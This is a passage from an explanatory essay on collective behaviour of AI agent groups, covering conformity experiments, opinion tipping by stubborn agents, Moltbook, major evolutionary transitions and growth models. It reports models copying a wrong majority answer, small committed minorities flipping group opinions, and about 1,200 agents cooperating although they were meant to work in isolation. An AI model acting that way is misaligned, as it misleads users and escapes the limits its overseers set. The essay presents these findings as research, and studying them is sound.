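The pull of the majority differs between models, and for most of them it weakens as the group grows. At some size, which De Marzo and colleagues call the critical group size, it falls to the threshold for full agreement. They estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pull was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku did not reach full agreement in any of 20 runs with 50 agents.

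In another simulation, a group had to split whenever its members failed to agree. A group of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B split step by step into smaller groups that held together, one of them with 25 members. Adding agents can therefore destroy a group's ability to agree, as well as create new group properties. Better models could agree in larger groups. The critical size, above which agreement fails, rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, though this trend is based on only a handful of models.

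*Science Advances* published the study in August 2026. The journal version gives the same limits for the same ten models, as Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures don't indicate what today's agents can do.

The comparison with people is also weaker than the preprint's title suggests. It relies on Dunbar's number, a much-debated estimate that a person can maintain about 150 to 300 stable relationships. The agents had no relationships to maintain, and each received a complete, current list of everyone else's choices, which villagers never get. A few thousand people in a stadium might also settle on k or z quickly if they could watch a running count on a screen.

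### Agreement without intelligence

A short program that counts the list and returns the more popular option would have an infinite β. A million copies of it would agree almost at once, in larger numbers than any of the language models did. Agreeing on an arbitrary option is therefore no sign of intelligence, and it doesn't make the group smarter. Agreement is useful in the same way as a rule of the road, because it lets the agents predict one another. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

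Like synchronized copies, a unanimous group does poorly on the synergy tests. The group does have a settled choice, which no member had at the start, so the first premise of the group claim holds here. But the second premise requires an ability, and the group has gained only agreement on a letter.

Following the majority can make a group less accurate when a question has a right answer. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes an experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia modelled on the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s. Models had to say, for example, which of two lines in a picture was as long as a third. They were right every time when they answered alone, but after reading that a group of others had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too. They did so more often if the prompt described the others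 as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots. Agents that see the majority's answer before they vote are therefore less independent, which makes their votes less useful.

### Sudden reversals

Most real choices are between options that the agents don't value equally. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore replaced the two letters with 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects from cats and dogs to criminal justice. They tested nine models, some of them newer, including GPT-5 mini, a Gemini 2.5 model and two versions of Qwen3. The formula needed one extra number, h, for how far a model leans towards the first opinion:

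P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

If the pull of the majority is strong and the leaning is weak, a group can settle on either opinion, including the one its members like less. This is possible when β is above 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. An agent with a leaning of that size would pick its favoured opinion 74% of the time if it saw an even split, and yet groups of agents with any weaker leaning can stay stuck on the other opinion. For β = 3, the same can happen to agents that would pick their favourite up to 93% of the time.

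The researchers saw this in groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. When the agents started evenly split, they always came to support "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of them started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group stayed with it. But when the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups moved to renewable energy wherever they started. More than 60% of the pairs of positions had two stable outcomes for Gemma, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

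In groups with two stable outcomes, change can be abrupt. The researchers added stubborn agents that supported one opinion whatever the others did. The rest of the group held its position until the stubborn agents reached a critical number, then flipped to the other side. This transition is discontinuous, like boiling, and removing the stubborn agents may not reverse it. In one run, 35 stubborn agents tipped a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents made no lasting difference, but for some pairs of opinions, a number equal to less than 10% of the group was enough.

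Two groups with identical members can therefore hold opposite opinions today because of who visited them last week, even though no member has any memory. This is a stronger example of a group property than agreement on a letter, because the only record of what happened is how opinions are spread across the group.

The word "misalignment" in the title overstates what the experiment shows. It means that a group ends up somewhere other than where it would go from an even start, which may or may not be what people want. The researchers also kept reasoning off or at a minimum in the models that offer it. An agent that reasoned before answering might keep its own view or find good arguments for conforming.

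The result counts against the idea of a prediction horizon. The tipping points that De Marzo and colleagues observed were close to those they had calculated from β and h, which describe how one agent reacts to a given list of opinions. At least for groups this simple, testing individual agents can show what the group will do, if the tests include a list of invented colleagues and their opinions. Such tests would reveal most of the danger of a sudden shift, which asking an agent alone would miss.

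### Conventions that spread from pair to pair

Languages and customs spread through meetings between a few people at a time, who rarely see what everybody else has chosen. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this kind of spread in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), using the naming game. In this game, two agents meet at random, each picks a name, and both earn points if the names match. Each agent saw only its partner's choice and remembered only its recent meetings, yet whole groups came to share one name.

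The groups favoured some names over others even when individual agents had no preference, which the researchers call collective bias. The researchers also found that a committed minority of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention if the minority was large enough.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the game to study the effects of group size. Their agents choose between two words, gain 100 points for a match, lose 50 for a mismatch, and remember their last five meetings. To simulate very large groups with little computation, the researchers recorded how a model responds to each of the 1,365 memories an agent can have, then used that record to simulate the agents.

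A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between the words "African" and "White". Groups of three agreed on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of a hundred in 98%, and groups of a thousand in every run. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Standard models of the naming game predict that a large group will magnify a preference its members already have, but not that it will develop a preference its members lack or reverse one they have. Groups of language models can do both because each model's choices depend on its memory. For instance, an agent may slightly prefer one word at first but abandon it more readily after a failed match than it would another.

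Adding agents can bring more order or less, depending on the kind of experiment. When agents choose from a list of everyone's opinions, larger groups of most models find it harder to agree. In the naming game, nearly all groups agree regardless of size, and larger groups are more predictable. This is likely partly because the list gets longer as the group grows, while an agent in the naming game deals with one partner at a time.

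A small test can therefore mislead, since a developer who tested five Llama agents would expect the wrong word from a hundred. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. For very large groups, however, Flint and colleagues could calculate the outcome with equations that use only the record of how one agent responds.

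### Moltbook and the talk of a singularity

In all these experiments, the researchers decide what options the agents have and which other agents' choices they see. Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026, seemed to show how agents behave when left to themselves. On it, AI agents write posts, comment and vote in thousands of topic-based communities. Within days of its opening, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion called Crustafarianism.

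Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, reports that Bill Lee, a BitGo board member, posted "We're in the singularity" in reaction to Moltbook, and that Musk replied "Yeah". A day later, Musk called it "Just the very early stages of the singularity" in response to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy was more guarded. He didn't know whether the agents would ever amount to a coordinated "skynet", the hostile machine network of the *Terminator* films, but he was certain that Moltbook was a computer security nightmare.

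Humans were probably behind much of what impressed people. The security firm Wiz found that some 17,000 human owners controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and an exposed database let anyone post under an agent's name. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish the agents' own activity from their owners' influence. The agents' software wakes them on a regular schedule, so an agent acting on its own should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner's intervention makes the intervals less regular.

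Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals scores 0, and one that posts at completely random times scores about 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5), 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1), and the rest as unclear.

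A 44-hour shutdown provided a check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Agents with irregular timing made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 37% overall. Of six episodes that had spread widely online, four began with accounts that posted irregularly, one came from the platform's own design and one had mixed origins.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. Suppose an agent that nobody is steering wakes every four hours and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time. Its score would be 0.95, and to get below 0.5 it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. The 15.3% is therefore better read as a minimum. Still, people spoke of a singularity mainly because of the episodes that spread online, and the data contain no clear case of such an episode starting without a person.

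### Did the agents influence one another?

Agents could still influence one another through posts that people prompted. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this by comparing what an agent posted before and after it commented on another agent's post. If the exchange had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been closer in meaning to the post it commented on than its earlier posts were. On average they were no closer, and the result was similar for randomly chosen posts that the agent had not commented on. Agents' later posts also did not become more similar to their own posts that had earned the most votes. The researchers call this "interaction without influence".

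In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. More than nine in ten authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

The sharpest changes on Moltbook came from its operators. Agents fetch a file of instructions from the platform, every 30 minutes by default, and follow it step by step. When the operators changed a firm rule, such as a limit on posting, behaviour changed at once across the network. A redesign in March halved daily posts. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the operators made it a step in the checklist. Anyone who sees thousands of agents change their behaviour together should first check whether they all received the same new instruction, because such a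 change requires no interaction between the agents.

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found more signs of influence. Agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes. They adopted the habits of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile comments early in a discussion also made later ones more hostile.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. An agent presumably reads a discussion before it replies, so hostility can spread within that discussion without changing what the agent writes elsewhere a week later. Lasting influence would require memory, and the studies disagree on whether Moltbook's agents had any. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that nothing persisted from one session to the next, while Li and colleagues say the agents had their own memory. The shared habits are harder to explain, but Li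 and colleagues mostly measured the subject matter and wording of posts, and an agent can pick up a community's habits without changing what it writes about.

The longest record covers Moltbook's first eight months, to October 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that the network as a whole resembles human ones. A few posts attract most of the comments, and the rate of new comments on a post falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age. But posts with ten times as many comments have only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. These patterns are properties of the group, but they are weak evidence that agents influence one another. A feed that puts popular posts at the top could produce much of the inequality even if no agent changed another's mind.

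In the same record, the number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch, then fell more than tenfold. If a runaway process had been starting, the number should have grown.

### Agents with a common goal

Unlike Moltbook, the AI Village gives its agents a shared goal. The nonprofit Sage started the project in April 2025. A few models from different companies each have their own computer, share a chat, and work in public on a goal that people set for them. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000. The agents answer one another and divide up tasks, but there are too few of them to show how a large group behaves.

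This summer, about 1,200 agents with a common goal began to cooperate, although they were meant to work in isolation, and reached results that none of them could have reached alone, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Moltbook had more than a hundred times as many active agents over its first eight months and produced nothing comparable. Its agents mostly ran on other models, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison suggests that agents' goals matter more than how many of them can communicate.

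## When several systems become one

A liver cell soon dies outside the body, though its distant ancestors lived independently. Biologists call it a major transition when descendants of independent organisms become parts of a larger one. An AI agent can usually still work without its team, but Evans and colleagues expect AI to develop along the same lines. Their claim therefore depends partly on what happened in the biological cases and how long it took.

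### How independent units join

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the theory in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) and listed eight transitions, from the first molecules enclosed in compartments to human societies with language. Szathmáry's *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015) revised the list to seven: the first cells, the genetic code, cells with a nucleus, plastids (the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis), multicellular organisms, insect and other animal societies, and human societies with language. He removed sex from the list, partly because a mating pair does not give rise to further mating pairs.

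The list covers two kinds of change. In one, units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. In the other, organisms gain a new way to store and pass on information, such as language. Most of the seven involve some of both.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) covers only transitions in which separate units join, and sets two conditions for them. The members must depend on one another so much that they can reproduce only as part of the group. Conflict within the group must also be negligible, so that natural selection shapes the group as if it were one organism. Many cooperative groups fail to meet one or both conditions.

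| Group | Mutual dependence | Negligible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants | Yes | Yes |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Melipona bees | Yes | No |
| Slime moulds | No | No |
| Humans | No | No |

The last row is awkward for Evans and colleagues, whose examples of earlier intelligence explosions include language, writing and bureaucracy. They can reply that Szathmáry's list includes human societies with language, but language is there largely as a new way of passing on information. The precedent therefore gives much more support to the idea that AI will change how knowledge accumulates than to the idea that many minds will fuse into one.

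A transition begins when units form a cooperative group. Among relatives, Hamilton's rule gives the condition for natural selection to favour costly help:

rB − C > 0

Here C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the one it helps, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For clones r is 1, so any help whose benefit exceeds its cost will spread. West and colleagues point out that species have become permanently multicellular only where daughter cells stay together after division, which makes the group a clone. Where unrelated cells gather from the surroundings, as in slime moulds, the cells can still live apart.

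The group then has to become an integrated whole whose members specialise and coordinate. Specialising helps if doubling the effort put into a job more than doubles the output. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between swimming and reproduction, and output is the square of effort. If both cells split their effort evenly, together they produce 0.5 units of each. If each does only one job, they produce 1 unit of each. But if output is the square root of effort, they do better as generalists, producing 1.4 units of each. Specialising also helps when jobs interfere with each other. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzyme that some bacteria use to take nitrogen from the air, so these bacteria do the two jobs in separate cells.

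Specialised members of a group eventually can't survive alone. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, this interdependence gives the larger unit emergent properties that its members cannot produce on their own. However, the single-celled ancestors of those members could feed, move and reproduce without help. So a group can have an ability that none of its members has simply because the members lost it. Likewise, the agents in the financial-report example needed one another only because someone had divided up the tools.

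### How long multicellularity took

Multicellularity is the most useful case because it evolved many times. *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity* (Lindsey, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of independent origins at 45 or more. Most of the resulting organisms stayed simple, with cells that stick together but differ little. Complex organisms, with distinct tissues and more signalling between cells, arose only six or seven times, according to *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* (Miao, Yin and colleagues, 2024). On these counts, only about one origin in seven led to complex organisms.

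Miao and colleagues recovered from shale 278 fossils of a thread-like organism, probably an alga, whose threads had up to about 20 cells. Complex multicellular organisms did not spread through the oceans until as much as a billion years later.

Lindsey and colleagues dated the steps in between for the volvocine algae, a group of freshwater algae that includes both single cells and large colonies. In *Volvox carteri*, the most specialised of them, thousands of cells swim and about eight reproduce. The researchers compared genes from 164 kinds of algae and plants, and used 14 fossils to calibrate the dates. *Volvox*'s ancestors separated from their single-celled relatives about 274 million years ago and were multicellular by about 247 million years ago. The last steps towards a full division of labour came about 98 million years ago, some 150 million years after the first colonies. Each date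 is uncertain by tens of millions of years. Sterile body cells evolved five times in the group and disappeared once.

Single cells can evolve into colonies very quickly. In *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, Halling, Goodson and colleagues (2026) placed *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled relative of *Volvox*, at the centre of a dish whose outer rings held thicker liquid, to imitate the cold seas of a time when ice covered most of the Earth. Within 30 days, or about 70 generations, the cells had evolved into colonies of four and eight that swam together. Single cells slowed from about 11 micrometres per second to 2 in the thickest liquid, but colonies swam at about 15. The colonies' descendants were still multicellular after another 70 generations in ordinary liquid.

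Forming a group took a month in the laboratory, while full integration took more than a hundred million years in nature. An observer at any point in that history would have seen no sudden break. Szathmáry calls the divide between bacteria-like cells and cells with a nucleus the biggest known discontinuity in evolution, but this is a gap between types of organism, and biologists still disagree about the order and speed of the steps that produced it.

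Proponents of the group claim can reply that engineers don't have to wait for mutations. If engineers know how to integrate a collective of agents, they might do so in a week. That is a reasonable argument for fast change, but it relies on what engineers can do and gets no support from the biological precedent. The precedent mainly suggests that groups form easily and that most never develop much further.

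### Turchin's metasystem transition

The physicist and cyberneticist Valentin Turchin described a more general idea, the metasystem transition, in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). In such a transition, several systems of the same kind come under a new control mechanism, and together they form a higher-level system. Turchin applied this to the whole history of mind. Simple reflexes control movement, learned associations control reflexes, human thought controls associations, and culture controls human thought. Turchin expected the systems below a new level of control to multiply once it exists, because a controller can use many more of them.

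Heylighen offered this as an alternative to the singularity of a single machine, with the global brain as the next level. Such a network doesn't have to reproduce, so AI collectives fit Turchin's idea much more easily than they fit the biological one.

The concept of a metasystem transition is so broad that it also covers very ordinary things. A central controller for a hundred thermostats is a metasystem, and so is an orchestrator that assigns work to three agents. Such a transition may therefore bring a large gain, a small one or a loss, as orchestrators did in the experiments with teams.

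### When a group has its own judgements

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit asked when a group counts as an agent in the philosophical sense, meaning something that has beliefs about the world and aims for it, and acts on both. This sense applies to people and companies as well as AI. A group agent's aims and judgements are not simply those of its members. List and Pettit's standard example, from legal theory, is a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, the defendant is liable if the contract was valid and the defendant broke its terms.

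| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break its terms? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A different voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all members equally, treat all questions alike, and always give a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

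The court can keep its judgements consistent by voting only on the premises and deriving the verdict from them. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. List and Pettit argue that a group that keeps its judgements consistent in this way has, in a modest sense, a mind of its own.

Its judgement can also be better than its members'. Suppose 1,001 AI agents each have a 70% chance of being right about each premise, all their errors are independent, and the defendant really is liable. An agent reaches the right verdict only if it is right about both premises, which happens 49% of the time. A majority vote on the verdict is right only about a quarter of the time. If the agents instead vote on each premise separately, both majorities are almost certain to be right, and so is the verdict derived from them.

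All of that gain comes from how someone counts the votes. Organisation can turn the same opinions into a much better decision without requiring a new kind of mind. But the gain depends on independent errors, which copies of one model are unlikely to make.

### Whether AI collectives qualify

Members of today's AI collectives rarely share a fate. An agent in the Navier–Stokes run could have worked on another problem the next day, and ending the run did not delete the model. All copies of a model disappear if its developer deletes it, whether or not they work together. Members would depend on each other more if developers trained specialised agents that could do nothing useful outside the collective. Developers might do this if specialists were cheaper to run, though a general model could still replace them.

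Reproduction looks easier for software than for any organism. An engineer can copy a whole collective, including the members' roles and memories, more faithfully than an ant colony can reproduce itself. Evolution also requires that the copies differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer descendants as a result. A company could arrange this by running a thousand differently organised teams and copying the most profitable ones. The company would then be selecting the teams, as a farmer selects cattle for breeding, and could stop whenever it liked.

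Conflict between AI agents depends more on their instructions than on whether they run on the same model. Under Hamilton's rule, copies of one model should cooperate like the cells of a body, because their relatedness, r, would be 1. But genes largely determine what an animal gains from helping, whereas an agent works largely for whatever goal its instructions give it. Two copies of the same model can bargain for a buyer and a seller, and agents on different models can share a goal. Developers can therefore remove much of the conflict within a collective by rewriting a prompt, and an outsider may be able to restore it the same way.

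Evans and colleagues call conflict a resource and don't want it to disappear. They propose that AI systems in different branches of government check one another, for example by having a judicial system review an executive system's risk assessments. Disagreement about facts is compatible with a major transition because the members can still want the same outcome, but checks and balances are useful because the parties may want different things. A collective organised like this would resemble a state more than an organism, and would by design fail one of West and colleagues' two conditions.

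Having its own aims may be the easiest criterion for a collective to meet. Suppose three agents vote on whether a project is useful and whether it is affordable, and a program starts every project that wins both votes. As in the court, the group may pursue a project that two of its three members oppose. The conventions in the last section that went against members' preferences were also group attitudes of a sort, but the groups did not base any plans on them. The 1,200 agents that METR investigated pursued a goal together, but each agent already had that goal. A stronger case would be a collective that kept pursuing an aim through setbacks even though neither its members nor its users had chosen that aim.

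### People and AI as one individual

Some biologists think the next transition could join people with AI. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that culture could supply the missing element, inheritance. Children already resemble their parents. If each child also received an AI system copied from the parents' systems, human-AI pairs would have descendants that resembled them, and natural selection could act on the pairs.

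Rainey and Michael Hochberg took this further in a September 2025 article in *PNAS*. *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2025) summarises their argument that people could become components of an entity that AI coordinates, because people shape AI while AI increasingly shapes what they think and do. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists early signs, including AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. The institute calls the idea speculative. Those signs show that people depend on AI, but not that human–AI pairs reproduce.

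Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three routes. In the first, AI systems that do not reproduce change the conditions under which people do. Today's language models fit this description, since developers retrain and update them but the models have no offspring in the Darwinian sense. In the second, AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with people. In the third, children inherit AI from their parents. Only the second and third routes could produce a new individual.

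Inheritance through children is too slow to cause a sudden break, because human generations are long. Even if people paired with inherited AI systems had 10% more children than everyone else, which would be a very large advantage, they would need about 96 generations, or some 2,400 years, to grow from 1% to 99% of the population.

Companies could change much faster. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, someone could install the system elsewhere, recruit new staff and create a similar company. Market competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves best, and these companies would have reason to keep employees who complied with the system.

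Rainey also warns that the side that starts a transition may not end up in charge. Cells with a nucleus arose when two microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. People could likewise become essential but subordinate parts of a larger system.

A new evolutionary individual need not be more intelligent. West and colleagues count aphids and the *Buchnera* bacteria inside them as a completed transition, but nobody thinks this made aphids more intelligent. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation would make a human–AI composite a single thinker. Whether the composite is a single thinker would matter more for a singularity than whether it reproduces.

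Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas explored the biological comparison in a working group they organised with Google's Alice Guan at the Santa Fe Institute on 17 and 18 September 2026. According to the institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, biologists, philosophers, computer scientists and others discussed symbiogenesis, the merging of organisms into new forms of life, as a way of thinking about AI. Evans called this approach promising. The group, which Google partly funded, plans a position paper and research on combined human–AI systems, so for now it offers a framework but no new evidence that a transition has begun.

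### A debate inside one model

A society may also exist inside a single model. The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), on which Evans and colleagues base their claim that reasoning models argue with themselves. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and to models without the same training in reasoning. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, and clashes between viewpoints.

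After adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of this behaviour on harder problems. In its reasoning on one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions.

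The researchers tested Gemini's ability to count voices on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its counts correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and it attributed 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show that Gemini can tell several voices from one person who keeps changing their mind, which is the distinction that matters here.

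To test for a causal effect, Kim, Lai and colleagues used a much smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They searched its internal activity for patterns that occur in conversation, and picked one associated with surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!". They then strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

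| Surprise pattern | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the surprise pattern doubled the model's accuracy and produced more conversational reasoning, so its effect is causal and large. It is less clear that the conversational reasoning caused the gain in accuracy, because the model also checked its work and backtracked more often, as a person might after a surprise. Randomly chosen conversational patterns improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than random patterns unrelated to conversation. In the researchers' statistical model, more checking and similar habits accounted for about a fifth of the gain, which leaves most of it unexplained. Weakening the surprise pattern lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points even though it suppressed conversational behaviour, so the model's ordinary performance on these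 puzzles evidently did not depend much on conversational reasoning.

Separate support comes from training experiments in which two small models gained accuracy faster when researchers first trained them on examples of dialogue rather than monologue, especially early on. Dialogue seems to be a good format for learning to reason, whether or not it amounts to a society.

### Where one system ends and another begins

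Biologists have a similar difficulty with siphonophores, sea creatures such as the Portuguese man o' war. Each is a colony of animal-like units that specialise in jobs such as feeding or reproduction, but the colony grows from a single fertilised egg and behaves much like one animal. Biologists can count it as one organism or many, depending on their purpose.

With AI, the number of systems also depends on what one counts.

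| What counts as a system | Debate inside DeepSeek-R1 | 10,000 copies of one model | Team of four different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A separate working memory | 1 | 10,000 | 4 |
| A distinct viewpoint | Several | Unknown | Unknown |

All the copies in the Navier–Stokes run used the same model at any one time, so nothing in the run happened between systems if a system is a trained model. If each viewpoint counts as a system instead, even a single model arguing with itself is an interaction between systems.

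Separate memory is the most useful boundary because it lets agents have private information, as in the example of the hospitals with confidential records. It also lets researchers block the messages between agents and see what changes, which is how Gao and colleagues showed that sharing results helped their research team. The voices in a single model's reasoning lack this separation, since everything one voice has written is available to all the others. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run, by contrast, exchanged messages only rarely.

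This boundary is real, but it is a matter of degree, and programmers can move it. A program that gives every agent the full notes of all the others nearly removes it. The number of systems can also rise and fall during a single job if agents copy themselves and later recombine, as Evans and colleagues describe.

Whether we count AI systems as one machine or many may therefore make less difference to a singularity than the rival accounts suggest. Suppose a model splits into a thousand copies, which design a better model together and then merge their findings. Good could call this a machine designing a better machine, and Evans and colleagues could call it the work of a society. They would still agree on what happened and how fast AI was improving. The boundary between systems would still matter to an engineer deciding which messages to monitor or which agents to shut down.

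How we distinguish one system from several also affects whether we can test the claim that intelligence explosions come from societies. If any inner argument makes a system plural, evidence of either a single model or a collective improving itself by reasoning would support the claim, making it hard to refute. If a society means agents with separate memories, researchers can test the claim by comparing those agents with one agent that has the same budget.

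### Whether superintelligence is already old

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, draws the widest boundary. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they have abilities that individuals lack. Weyl sees AI as another way to extend human relationships, and thinks that engineers who separate it from people make it dangerous and less useful.

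In Weyl's account, common knowledge lets individuals act together. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act on it together only after a child laughs and each person learns that the others see it too. Organisations also have to choose what to tell each member. After the Second World War, Japanese factories gave workers selected information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. Designers of AI collectives likewise have to choose which results each agent should see.

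If Weyl is right, the transition to collective superintelligence happened long ago. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Andersson and Czárán propose that a new kind of human unit appeared even earlier, when closed groups of people with their own culture became a primitive higher-level organism more than 500,000 years ago. Yohay Carmel's *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* does not go that far. It finds that human societies have grown larger and more specialised, and their members more dependent on one another, but this does not make a society a unit that reproduces in the Darwinian sense.

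Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because ASI as defined earlier has to outperform the organisations that Weyl calls superintelligent. But his examples also weaken the inference from group abilities to a singularity. Companies and states have long had abilities beyond those of any member, and most of them did not set off an intelligence explosion or end human affairs as people knew them.

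AI collectives could still grow and change faster than these older groups. A company may need years to recruit and train a thousand people, whereas an engineer with enough computers can start a thousand trained agents in minutes. An improvement to one agent's instructions can reach all the others just as quickly.

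## Growth that feeds on itself

A company that starts a thousand agents today will still have a thousand next year unless it buys more computing power, however well the agents work together. A new group ability does not by itself make the group grow. A singularity in the mathematical sense, where some quantity reaches infinity in a finite time, also needs a feedback loop in which the group's output provides more or better members, whose output then does the same.

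### When reinvestment runs away

Let n be the size of a collective whose output is proportional to n^γ. If the collective spends a constant share of its output on new members, then

dn/dt = s·n^γ

Here dn/dt is the number of members the collective adds per year, and s combines the members' productivity with the share they reinvest. The exponent γ (gamma) describes the returns to size. Doubling the collective's size multiplies its output by 1.74 if γ is 0.8, by 2 if γ is 1, and by 2.3 if γ is 1.2.

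Set the starting size to n = 1, which can stand for a thousand agents as easily as for one. If γ is exactly 1, the solution is n = e^(st). For any other γ, dividing both sides by n^γ and integrating gives

n = [1 + (1 − γ)st]^(1/(1 − γ))

If γ is below 1, the collective keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If γ equals 1, the percentage rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If γ is above 1, the term 1 − γ is negative, so the square bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/((γ − 1)s), when n is infinite. The table shows how many times its original size the collective reaches if s is 0.5 a year.

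| After | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 years | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three cases are so close that nobody could tell them apart from ordinary data.

Suppose an engineer finds a better way to organise the agents, which doubles s. With γ at 0.8, the collective is 243 times its original size after ten years instead of 32 times, but its growth still slows down. With γ at 1, it grows about 22,000-fold in that time and remains finite at every date. With γ at 1.2, its size becomes infinite in year five instead of year ten. So a one-off gain in organisation, however large, can't cause a singularity that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

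The exponent also has to stay above 1. If it fell from 1.2 to 0.8 at the end of year nine, the growth rate would drop from 500% a year to 5%.

### The human population

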